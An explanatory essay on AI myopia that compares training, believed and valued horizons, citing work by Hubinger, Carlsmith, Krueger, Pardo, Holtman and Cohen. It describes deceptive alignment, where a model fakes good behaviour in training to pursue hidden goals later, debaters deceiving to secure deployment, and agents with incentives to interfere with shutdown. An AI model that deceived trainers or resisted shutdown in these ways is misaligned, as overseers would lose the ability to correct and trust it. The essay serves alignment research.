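# Subjective and objective episode horizons in definitions of AI myopia

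## What myopia and an episode mean

In AI safety, a myopic system is one that does not sacrifice reward now for gains later. Several proposals for building safe AI rely on this property, because a system with no stake in later events has no reason to behave well today in order to do something else tomorrow. But people use the word "myopia" in two ways. Some mean that developers rewarded the system only for near-term results during training. Others mean the way the finished system makes decisions, which depends partly on how long it expects its current task to last. A system trained on ten-minute tasks can still act as if its task had no end, and it is then unclear whether to call it myopic.

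### Reward, return and episodes

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment and learns from a numerical reward it receives after each action. The agent's policy is its rule for acting. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, which may be deterministic or give each action a probability. For a chatbot, the state is roughly the conversation so far, and the policy is the probabilities the network assigns to possible next pieces of text.

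A single reward covers a single moment. The quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, and the usual formula shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, at the end of a 15-step route and 0.84 at the end of a 17-step route. This gives the agent a mild reason to take the shorter route. A γ of 1 means no discounting, and the return can be infinite in a task that never ends. Any smaller γ keeps it finite. For example, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that a constant reward R at every step adds up to R/(1 − γ).

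Murphy also interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the interaction would have a 1% chance of ending at each step and would last about a hundred steps on average. The same γ can therefore represent how much an agent cares about later rewards or how likely it thinks it is to be around to collect them. Both interpretations give the same formula and the same behaviour. Much of the trouble with the word "myopia" comes from this kind of ambiguity.

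A modern policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A gradient update changes those numbers slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which asks whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, a model acts at time t1, gold coins arrive at t5 as a result, and the update at t6 depends on how many arrived. Coins that arrive after t6 don't affect that update.

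An episode is a stretch of interaction after which reward is settled and, usually, the environment resets. Murphy calls a task episodic if the interaction stops once the agent enters a terminal state, after which a new episode may begin from a new initial state. Tasks with no such stopping point are continuing. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that episodes are independent, so one episode does not affect the dynamics of the next. Games of chess fit this description well.

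Other tasks fit it badly. Researchers often impose a maximum episode length so that an agent does not wander for hours in an uninteresting part of its environment. The same thesis classifies the resulting trajectories as segments of full episodes, since no terminal state ended them. Nothing happens in the simulated world when the trainer stops recording, so an agent that cannot observe a clock could not predict the cut-off. The boundary is even less clear for chatbots. Carlsmith notes that the definitions he found describe an episode as the states between the initial and terminal states, without explaining how to choose those two states. He distinguishes the intuitive episode, the natural-seeming unit that developers choose, such as one game or conversation, from the incentivized episode, the period after an action that contains the consequences training directly pressures the model to care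 about.

### How the word entered AI safety

"Myopic" already had a technical meaning in reinforcement learning. When the discount factor γ is 0, the return includes only the first reward. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), which follow the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because it tries to maximise only immediate reward.

Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019) defines myopia differently, without using γ. Its myopic agent looks for the best answer to the single question it has been given and does not consider long-term consequences. Hubinger wanted a property that an overseer could verify by looking inside a model, and he pictured it as a stop-gradient, which blocks optimisation along one path in machine-learning code. He argued that an ordinary agent already has something similar, because it changes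 its beliefs to match the world but does not change the world to match its beliefs. A myopic agent would have a similar block around the question it was given.

Hubinger wanted myopic models because of deceptive alignment, the worry that a system might behave well in training only to keep its goals intact and pursue them later. Suppose a model wants something its developers do not want, and understands that acting on it now would lead to an update that removes the goal. If it cares about the future, its best plan is to do what the developers reward and wait until deployment. This means giving up something now for a later gain, so a model that gives later events no weight has no reason to do it. Hubinger concluded that myopia would "at least prevent deceptive alignment", though it would not make a system safe by itself. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, reduces the problem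 to a button that gives an agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive model would. Xu and Hubinger wanted agents that reliably press it, and listed several ways in which agents with short-sighted motives might still hold back.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, was doubtful for a different reason. He commented on Hubinger's post that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the remaining half. The objection is sound, but it concerns how much damage an agent can do within its window, while Hubinger's claim was only about the incentive to wait.

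Later in 2019, Demski published a post called *Defining Myopia*, and readers complained that it didn't define the term. One had wanted a succinct definition and finished more confused than before, and another agreed that the title and contents did not match. The post does contain a formal definition, but not one a newcomer could use. Demski replied about five months later that he had been treating myopia as a "focusing object" and thought any definition, including his own, was too hasty to capture everything he wanted to point at. He had at first used another term, "partial agency", so that people would not expect something well defined. He offered examples instead: stop-gradients; greedy algorithms, which never look ahead; the one-way rule that a map should fit its territory; and causal decision theory, a rule for choosing actions that ignores some lines of influence between an act and the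 world.

Hubinger later conceded that the term "myopia" was "very overloaded", and gave three conflicting senses for training procedures alone. In the first, a procedure is myopic if γ = 0. In the second, it must also favour, in the long run, agents that refuse to cooperate with their own past selves in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In the third, it is myopic if no human looks at the model's output to evaluate it.

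### Steps and episodes

Hubinger's proposal *AI safety via market making* clears up some of the confusion about myopia by separating per-step from per-episode myopia. An agent with per-step myopia tries to do well only on the current step. An agent with per-episode myopia may plan ahead within the episode but gives no weight to anything after it. Later writers also call this episodic myopia, meaning that the model cares only about what happens in the current training episode. If each game is an episode, a chess program that gives up its queen to force mate five moves later is not myopic per step, but it can be myopic per episode. It would not be myopic per episode if it deliberately lost a game to do better in later ones.

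The discount factor γ applies to the steps within an episode, and setting γ = 0 gives per-step myopia. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no discount factor between episodes, only a boundary past which the agent is not supposed to optimise.

Hubinger's proposal shows why a designer might want per-step or per-episode myopia. One model predicts what a human will come to believe about a question, while a second supplies arguments and earns reward for each shift it causes. If the second model looks beyond the current step, it does best by releasing its information in tiny pieces and collecting reward for each, so the scheme needs per-step myopia. Debate, a related scheme in which two models argue before a human judge, can only use per-episode myopia, since a good debater has to think several turns ahead. A debater that wanted to maximise its reward across all debates could behave deceptively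 in some of them to secure its deployment. According to *AI safety via market making*, per-episode myopia rules that out, but Hubinger thought it very hard to enforce. Per-step myopia can be checked by detecting whether a model does any multi-step optimisation, whereas checking for per-episode myopia requires working out whether that optimisation crosses the episode boundary. This assumes that the model and its trainers put the boundary in the same place.

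### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Myopic training rewards a system only for near-term results. Myopic cognition is decision-making inside the system that gives no weight to later results. *Open Problems with Myopia* explicitly uses "myopia" to mean the cognition. It states that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that nobody yet knew precisely what myopic cognition is.

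There is a neat mathematical reason why the training cannot guarantee the cognition. Suppose a supervisor gives every action a an immediate score M(s, a) in state s, and the learner has γ = 0, so that it only ever tries to get a high score on the present step. Now define a reward for an ordinary, far-sighted learner with some discount factor γ above zero:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

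Here s′ is the next state. Rearranging the equation shows that M(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, which is the condition that defines the best achievable long-run value under R. So every short-sighted scoring rule has a corresponding far-sighted one under which the same actions are best. If planning helps a learner do well on one, it also helps on the other.

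Suppose an agent adds one feature to a piece of software per episode, and a human scores each feature by guessing how many new users it will bring. The training process never receives actual user numbers, so it is fully myopic. But an agent that learns to forecast user growth and picks features accordingly will match the human's guesses best, and the updates will reinforce that behavior. The scores don't determine whether the agent wants more users or forecasts growth only because the forecast predicts its score.

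People who disagreed about the value of myopic training agreed that it might not make an agent think short-sightedly. Its defenders mostly argue from the incentives that the training gives the agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "myopic" in this incentive-based sense. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the learner optimises over a short span and the overseer supplies the foresight. This is meant to keep agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward in ways nobody wanted.

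### Gold coins in a ten-minute window

In an example from Carlsmith, developers train a model to get as many gold coins as possible within a ten-minute window. Reward comes at the end of the window, and coins gained later don't affect any update. The model might learn the goal "maximize gold coins in the next ten minutes". It might also learn "maximize gold coins over all time", which could earn the same reward and which training might favour for some unrelated reason, such as simplicity.

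Carlsmith contrasts two goals, and a small addition to the example shows a contrast between two beliefs. Suppose the agent can at any time buy a mine that costs five coins and yields one coin a minute. The mine returns nine coins if bought with nine minutes left, but only two if bought with two minutes left. At minute eight, an agent that thinks the window closes at minute ten will refuse the mine, while an agent that thinks the window never closes will buy it. If training only ever offers mines in the first minute, both agents buy and collect the same reward, so no update distinguishes them.

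Four different lengths of time are in play here, and they can all differ.

| Horizon | Meaning | In the gold-coin case |
|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | How far after an action its consequences can still affect the updates to the system | Ten minutes at most |
| Believed horizon | How long the system takes its current episode to last, as its choices show | Ten minutes, or no end in sight |
| Valued horizon | How far ahead outcomes matter to the system for their own sake | This window's coins, or coins over all time |
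| Run length | How long the system in fact keeps acting in use before someone resets or stops it | Ten minutes, or a month if the developers leave it on |

The training horizon is a fact about the training process, and anyone with access to the details could in principle work it out. The believed horizon is a fact about the agent, and "believes" need only mean that the agent chooses as if the episode had a certain length. The believed horizon is easy to confuse with the valued horizon because they can lead to the same choice. An agent that expects the episode to continue may buy the mine at minute eight, but so will an agent that knows the window is about to close and wants coins for all time, provided the mine keeps producing afterwards.

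Now suppose an agent has a training horizon of ten minutes and wants coins from its current episode, but is indifferent to any that come later. It has also acquired an open horizon, meaning it doesn't expect the episode to end soon. It buys the mine at minute eight, and would buy one that took a year to pay for itself, even though its developers never rewarded it for anything beyond ten minutes. Is an agent myopic if it cares only about its current episode but expects that episode to continue indefinitely?

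## The horizon that training sets

In the gold-coin example, the training horizon is ten minutes because Carlsmith stipulated it. Developers of real systems also specify an episode length, such as one game, one conversation, or 200 steps. But training updates can still respond to what happens after that point, and with some common training methods they do, without anyone having planned it. An agent that optimizes for results beyond its nominal episode may therefore be doing what its training rewarded. To judge whether such an agent is myopic, one first has to work out how long its training horizon was.

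### Competing definitions of an episode

According to Carlsmith, the incentivized episode, the period whose consequences training directly pressures a model to care about, cannot be longer than the training run, whatever the algorithm. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update could have responded to anything later. It may be only a week or a single move, and determining its length requires knowing the details of the training process.

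The bound limits which outcomes training can respond to, but it doesn't rule out a trained model caring about later ones. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for concern about the next trillion years, though some people have that concern.

Carlsmith also counts a consequence only if it happens and then affects an update. Suppose a supervisor watches an action at t1, predicts at t2 how many gold coins it will bring at t5, and updates the model at t3 based on that prediction. If the prediction is perfect, the update is identical to the one a trainer would make after counting the coins. Carlsmith still leaves t5 outside the incentivized episode, because the coins themselves had no influence on the update. He accepts that good forecasts could still train a system to plan far ahead, as with the human who guessed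 how many users each software feature would bring, or the overseers in MONA.

A comment on the forum LessWrong about Carlsmith's section argues that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith defines this episode as a unit of time beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care. The commenter replies that nobody can know this by definition for any unit shorter than the whole of training. Developers know which events cause the updates but don't know by definition what the updates encourage, so the commenter prefers the term "incentivizing episode". The commenter's main example is a developer with superb tools for reading a network's internals, who rewards activity inside the model that amounts to caring about events after some time t. All the reward arrives before t. It would be odd to say that this training doesn't directly pressure the model to care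 about what happens after t, yet Carlsmith's definition seems to require us to.

The commenter also doubts that "direct" pressure is the right thing to look for. An update changes the model's behaviour inside and outside the episode through the same mechanism, and the effects inside are just easier for people to predict. If a goal that extends beyond the episode tends to occur with high reward inside it, training will favour that goal, even if a narrower goal could have earned as much reward.

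Carlsmith had already conceded part of this objection. He grants that "maximize gold coins over all time" might earn more reward than the ten-minute goal, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves the model more capacity for collecting coins, and that it would then be natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards it. He still calls the goal beyond-episode and leaves the exact definition to others. The objection defeats any argument from "the rewards stop at ten minutes" to "training gives no push towards longer goals", but not the narrower claim that coins arriving after the last update played no part in any update. The training horizon depends only on that narrower claim, so it leaves open what the model ends up wanting.

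*Fitness-Seekers*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about models that pursue whatever training selects for, instead defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode in this sense can be shorter or longer than a transcript. If a developer rewards a model for some work and then separately rewards it for confessing to any cheating in that work, one transcript contains two episodes. If a single reward covers work from several transcripts, those transcripts form one episode.

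Researchers can apply this definition by reading the code that assigns rewards, but it is less clear when rewards arrive at several points. Suppose a model gets one reward at step 10 and another at step 20. In basic reinforcement learning, training credits an action at step 5 with both rewards and an action at step 15 with only the second, so the two actions have different horizons even though they belong to the same run. Redwood Research acknowledges this difficulty and describes a second kind of model, which pursues only the return on its current action, regardless of the rest of the episode. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models, the two kinds of model behave identically.

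Researchers who build long-running agents use the word differently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on language-model agents and finds that they use basic terms inconsistently. It defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions needed to complete it, which depends on the task and not on the agent attempting it. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. A session is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent, within limits set by the interface. A session can contain many episodes or none, and one episode can run across several sessions if the system saves its state in between. None of these definitions involves reward or updates, so they apply equally to an agent that is not being trained.

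Suppose an agent works on one software bug through three separate chats. A test suite then gives a single reward for the fix. Afterwards the agent writes an account of any shortcuts it took, and a grader rewards the account separately.

| Definition | What sets the boundary | In the software example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive episode (Carlsmith) | The developers' choice of a natural-seeming unit | One chat, or the whole bug, as they prefer |
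| Incentivized episode (Carlsmith) | The last consequence that training directly pressures the model to care about | From each action in the fix to the test result, unless something extends it |
| Shared reward (Redwood Research) | Which actions receive the same reward | All work on the fix; the account is a separate episode |
| Attempt (Chen and colleagues) | The start and end of one try at the task | The try at the bug, spread over three sessions |

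A developer who says that the agent "trains on single-chat episodes" could be correctly describing the intuitive episode even if the reward covers three chats. Alex Ray, who worked on the Safety Gym test environments, tentatively predicted that episode boundaries would prove "weak and permeable" and would probably become obsolete.

### What happens at a time limit

Simulated robots usually learn in short runs, because frequent resets expose them to more varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents trained with the same time limit can learn to plan for a fixed period or an indefinite one, depending on a single line of the learning rule.

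Many algorithms learn a value function, an estimate v̂(s) of the return an agent can expect from state s onwards. After each step the algorithm moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards a target y. In the middle of an episode the target is the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

Bootstrapping means using an estimate in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet. If the robot falls over and the run really ends, there are no future rewards, so the target is just y = r. When a run stops at a time limit, the algorithm can use the same target, which treats the time limit as a real ending, or it can use y = r + γv̂(s′), which treats it as an interruption and adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

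The two targets produce very different values near the limit. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. Ten steps before the limit, its future rewards are worth about 9.6 if the target counts nothing after the limit, but 100, as at any other step, if the algorithm bootstraps there. Under the first target, the robot therefore loses little by throwing itself forward and falling near the limit, while under the second it should protect its balance.

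Both behaviours appeared in Pardo and colleagues' experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. An agent given its remaining time learned to jump at the end of the run and collapse on landing, which they called a "photo finish". An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit trained only on 200-step runs but could then hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

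By Carlsmith's causal test, the second agent's training horizon was at most 200 steps, because nothing after step 200 ever happened in training. But an action at step 199 that left the robot off balance would still have a lower target, because the estimated value of being off balance is low. The algorithm learned that estimate from earlier moments in other runs, when an off-balance robot went on to fall. The value estimate plays the same role as Carlsmith's forecasting supervisor. For practical purposes, the discount factor sets how far ahead this agent learns to plan, and the 200-step limit only sets how much experience the trainer records at a time. Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat such limits as true endings when the task has no natural end, so a developer can't assume that a particular codebase estimates value past the limit, or that it treats the limit as an ending.

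Whether an agent can observe the time remaining is a separate matter. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on a small grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, standing still carried none, and each episode lasted three steps. The first agent could observe the time remaining and did not bootstrap at the time limit. It went to the nearest prize if it could get there in three steps and otherwise stood still. The second bootstrapped at the limit and went for the more valuable prize, however far away it was. The third could not observe the time remaining and did not bootstrap at the limit. It always headed for the nearest prize, even when it couldn't arrive in time.

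That last result occurs because an agent without a clock can't distinguish a square with three steps left from the same square with one step left, so it averages the two cases. By Pardo and colleagues' formula for this grid, a square four moves from the larger prize gets an estimated value of about 12, although no three-step run starting there could reach the prize. The agent plans further ahead than its training ever rewarded, only because it can't observe when the episode will end.

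They also built a small problem in which the best action depends on how much time is left. An agent can stay in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent without a clock can't learn this, and the best it can do is never jump. On 19 simulated control tasks, adding the remaining time to the agent's input significantly improved the performance and stability of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The clock affects whether the agent can tailor its behaviour to the rewards used in its updates, but not which rewards those are. It therefore bears on how long a system thinks its episode is.

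### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Even when every episode really ends, an agent's actions can change the situation in which its next episode begins. Whether training rewards an agent for setting up good later episodes depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith calls it an easy mistake to assume that it does because such agents collect more reward overall, and he tentatively attributes this mistake to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

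In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners with γ = 0 really ignore future rewards. They were concerned about systems that improve their scores by changing the world that supplies their inputs, such as a news recommender that becomes more accurate by driving away the readers it finds hard to predict. A learner that optimizes only immediate reward has no incentive to do this, because the benefit comes later.

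In the test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current step's reward and subtracts 1 from the next step's. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages −1/2. A learner should therefore cooperate if its γ exceeds 1/2 and defect if its γ is 0. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as failure because it shows that the supposedly myopic learner has responded to a later reward. Carlsmith uses a similar case in which each day is an episode and an agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent.

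Basic policy-gradient learning passes this test. The agent has a single adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting, and it can't see its previous move. Let q be the probability that it cooperated yesterday. Defecting today earns q − 1/2 on average, and cooperating today earns q − 1. The gap is 1/2 whatever q is, so on average each update makes defection more likely. Cooperating today raises tomorrow's reward, but tomorrow's update credits that reward to tomorrow's action.

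This shows that the causal test is too broad. Each act of cooperation changes the next reward and therefore the next update. If any influence on a later update were enough to extend the training horizon, the horizon here would cover all of training, yet the agent would still learn to defect. A consequence lengthens the horizon only if the training process credits it to the action that caused it.

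Carlsmith reports this argument from conversations with researchers and notes its resemblance to causal decision theory, but he wasn't fully satisfied with it. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it has inherited a good day, when cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns 11, or a bad day, when they earn 0 and 1. Suppose also that updates are stronger when reward exceeds expectations. Good days then strongly reinforce the agent's behaviour, and because good days result from earlier cooperation, training might favour cooperation. However, a good day reinforces defection in an agent that happens to defect slightly more than it reinforces cooperation in an agent that happens to cooperate, so averaged over both, training still pushes towards defection. This no longer holds if cooperating today makes it more likely that today is a good day, which happens if the agent's choices are correlated over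 time and the algorithm pools its experience from different periods.

Q-learning can do that. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and in Krueger and colleagues' version the estimate was the average of all rewards that had followed the action, with γ = 0. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent in a long run of cooperation mostly gets 0 for cooperating after cooperating, and an agent in a long run of defection mostly gets −1/2 for defecting after defecting. The averages therefore depend on the agent's earlier actions as well as its current one. If the estimate for defecting becomes higher, the agent switches and gets 1/2 once, but then gets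 −1/2 for each further defection until the average falls and it switches back.

Ten of 30 agents settled into cooperating most of the time, with estimates for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. The other 20 always defected, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. But to get it, the experimenters had to give each agent an artificial memory of a bad defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without a setup like this, the agents always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee a one-step horizon, though it gives little reason to expect a longer one to arise by accident.

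### Selection above the updates

Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, causes more trouble. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval and kept γ = 0 in every learner.

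The ranking rewards past cooperation, a benefit that the learners' own updates ignore. If two learners defect on the last step, the one that cooperated on the step before earns 1/2 and the one that defected earns −1/2, so the first gets copied. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that cooperation became common only with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the ranking more chances to spread it.

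Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when the ranking seems to take no account of past rewards. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one of them defects, it earns 1/2, and the method replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it defected on the step before. On the step after that, by the payoffs in the table, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, so the next agent copied is a cooperator. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it ranks higher because of the state it inherited.

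To separate this effect from longer-range optimisation, Krueger and colleagues replaced the ranking with a policy-gradient method that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. A learner's horizon can therefore grow because an outer process sums rewards over a longer period, or because that process treats inherited advantages as the result of good choices.

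The same thing happened without any reinforcement learning. In a second test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so its best guess for each was 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test, but adding population-based training often made them accept a worse guess now for an easier problem later. In a simulated news service with ten kinds of reader, recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner and also changed readers' interests faster and further. Compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without it, they changed readers' interests more only when they were over 60% accurate. Below that level, they changed them less.

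Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that cooperating benefits whichever rival comes next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation down close to its ordinary level, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. With context swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. The method didn't help in the news simulation, where the copies of the environment become different over time and a good policy for one may be bad for another.

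These are toy systems, one of them with a single adjustable number, and they don't show how strong the same pressure would be on a large model. Carlsmith expects such outer loops to matter less than gradient updates, which act on the model far more often and more precisely. In his example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the trainers keep the one that does best in the final game. An agent that could give up earlier games to win the last one would have an advantage, but the trainers make only one selection. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the one that works best apply an even vaguer pressure of the same kind.

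### Computation that serves later tokens

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. Carlsmith warns that treating each prediction as a one-token episode is misleading, because training a transformer, the network design behind these models, can favor computation at one token that helps predict later ones.

At each token a transformer produces a set of internal numbers, h, which the network can consult at later tokens. Training tries to reduce the sum of the prediction errors ℓ over the whole text. The pressure on the internal numbers at token i is therefore

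$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i} + \sum_{t>i} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_i}$$

The left-hand term is the pressure to predict the token right after i, and the sum is the pressure to make later predictions easier. For example, when a model reads an opening bracket, recording that the bracket is open helps little in predicting the next word but a lot in predicting the closing bracket twenty words later. If capacity is short, training may favour a slightly worse prediction now in return for better ones later.

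But this applies only to the model's internal computation, not to its outputs. During this kind of training the next token comes from the text, whatever the model predicted, so the model can't lower its error by steering the text towards something easy to predict. The training horizon is therefore a single token for predictions, while for internal computation it extends to the end of the stretch of text the model processes at once. Hubinger's stop-gradient could remove this difference. If the trainer blocked the sum in the formula, training would shape the computation at each token only for its own prediction, and the model would presumably predict less well.

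Reinforcement learning on chat responses also changes the horizon for outputs, which becomes the length of the response, or longer if one reward covers several responses. This is because the model now writes its own tokens, each token affects those that follow, and a reward at the end typically applies to all of them.

### Finding the training horizon of a given set-up

Carlsmith advises studying the details of the training process first and then running experiments. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks of up to 200 actions, with one reward from tests at the end of each task. The agent keeps a notes file that survives from one task to the next. The company trains twenty versions in parallel and every week replaces the worst four with copies of the best four on a benchmark. The company's engineers describe the episode as 200 actions. The following steps would check that description.

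1. Find the date of the last update. Nothing after it can have influenced training, so it gives an upper limit. If the company goes on training the agent after release, the limit keeps moving.

2. Pick one action and list every reward that training credits to it. For the coding agent's fiftieth action, this is the test result at the end of the task. If the company pooled the results of five tasks into one reward, the list would extend across all five.

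3. Read what the code does when an agent reaches the time limit. If it adds an estimate of future value at action 200, the agent learns to leave the software in a good state for work that never takes place, and the discount factor matters more than the limit.

4. Look for anything that survives the reset. Here it is the notes file, which lets the agent make later tasks easier. This alone doesn't lengthen the horizon, but it creates something that a longer horizon could reward.

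5. Check how the algorithm assigns credit across the reset. A plain policy gradient credits each task's reward to that task's actions. A method that averages rewards over a long history could credit good notes to whatever the agent happened to be doing when it benefited from them.

6. Find every selection step above the ordinary updates, and note what it measures, how often it acts and how many candidates it compares. If the versions keep their notes files during the benchmark, the weekly replacement favours an agent that spent effort on notes several days earlier. The horizon for that pressure is at least a week. Clearing the files before the benchmark would remove this route.

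7. Separate outcomes from forecasts. If a human grader marks code up because it looks easy to maintain next year, next year's maintenance has no causal influence on the update, but the agent may still learn to plan for it. Record the length of the forecast separately.

8. For a language model, give separate answers for internal computation and for outputs. Prediction errors on later tokens shape the computation at earlier ones even in training that never rewards the model for steering what comes next.

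9. Run a test in which an agent must give up reward now to gain more after the supposed boundary. The test should be simple enough that an agent under pressure to make the trade would learn to, since a weak agent may fail to make it merely because it is weak. Repeat it while moving agents between copies of the environment. If the sacrifices stop, the later reward was reaching the agent through the environment it left behind, and the training horizon was longer than the nominal episode.

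## The horizon that a system believes it faces

A believed horizon is harder to find than a training horizon, because two agents with identical training can expect episodes of different lengths. The easiest cases are theoretical agents whose designers specified how far ahead the agent plans or what it assumes about the end of its episode. Most current systems are neural networks whose designers specified neither, so the main evidence is the choices the networks make.

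### A planner that looks N steps ahead

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes agents that choose actions using a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. He distinguishes the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers observations, from the planning world, a model that the agent's software builds to decide what to do next. At each step, his short-time-horizon agent does the following:

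1. It adds its latest observation to a record of everything it has seen.
2. A learning system turns the record into a prediction function, which estimates how the environment will respond to each action.
3. Starting from the current state, the software combines the prediction function with the reward function to build a planning world that stops after N steps.
4. The software finds the policy that collects the most reward in the planning world, and the agent takes the action that this policy recommends in the real world.

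The agent then repeats the process, and can go on acting forever. If N is ten minutes, at minute 30 the agent plans as far as minute 40, and at minute 31 as far as minute 41, so it never reaches the end it plans for.

The agent's record has plenty of evidence that it keeps going after N steps. Holtman considers agents that learn a model of their own behaviour from such a record, but he never uses that model to build a planning world, so learning more about itself can't lengthen the agent's horizon. In one sense this agent doesn't believe that anything will end in ten minutes, since its prediction function includes no such event. But it chooses like an agent that expects only ten more minutes, so its believed horizon, which is defined by its choices, is ten minutes.

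Holtman claims three benefits. The agent never works to gain new capabilities that would become useful only after more than N steps, so overseers have less to foresee when they interpret its actions. A reward function that assigns the wrong value to events in the far future does no immediate harm. And if humans ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

The claim about investment is true as he states it, but an agent can still grow through a series of small investments, each recouped within N steps. The moving horizon also gives different results from a fixed deadline. An agent that expected the window to close at minute ten refused the gold mine at minute eight, but Holtman's agent with a ten-minute N would buy it, because it would plan ahead to minute 18.

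Another of Holtman's agents has the opposite mismatch. A safety interlock stops it after a fixed number of steps, in case its human overseers can no longer act, but Holtman leaves the interlock out of the planning world, which has no end. The agent therefore plans as if it will run forever and has no direct incentive to prevent the shutdown. Holtman says that only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and that the agent in the learning world is a different agent. He therefore rejects the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice the interlock and remove it to get more reward, because it treats the two as the same. He accepts that the agent can still have other incentives to interfere with a shutdown, for example if its plan involves threatening people who could press a stop button.

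Holtman's designs show that an agent's believed horizon can be shorter or longer than its run length, and that a designer may want either. The designs depend on a separate planning module with an adjustable N.

### A boxed agent that has to learn when its rewards are final

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) specifies which rewards the agent tries to maximize but leaves it to learn what affects them. The theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator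 returns and begins it, which locks the door again. Each episode also has a time limit.

At step j of episode i, which has m steps, BoMAI chooses actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right]$$

BoMAI's objective is the expected sum of the rewards left in the current episode, excluding those from later episodes. The agent can influence the outside world only through an operator who leaves the room, and by then the rewards for the episode are final, so gaining power outside is useless to it. But Cohen and colleagues point out that "the agent must believe this". BoMAI starts without true beliefs and has to learn how its world works.

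BoMAI gives a prior probability to every world-model in a very large set, updates those probabilities as it observes more, and plans each episode with the model that is most probable when the episode begins. A human mentor sometimes takes over for a whole episode, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes.

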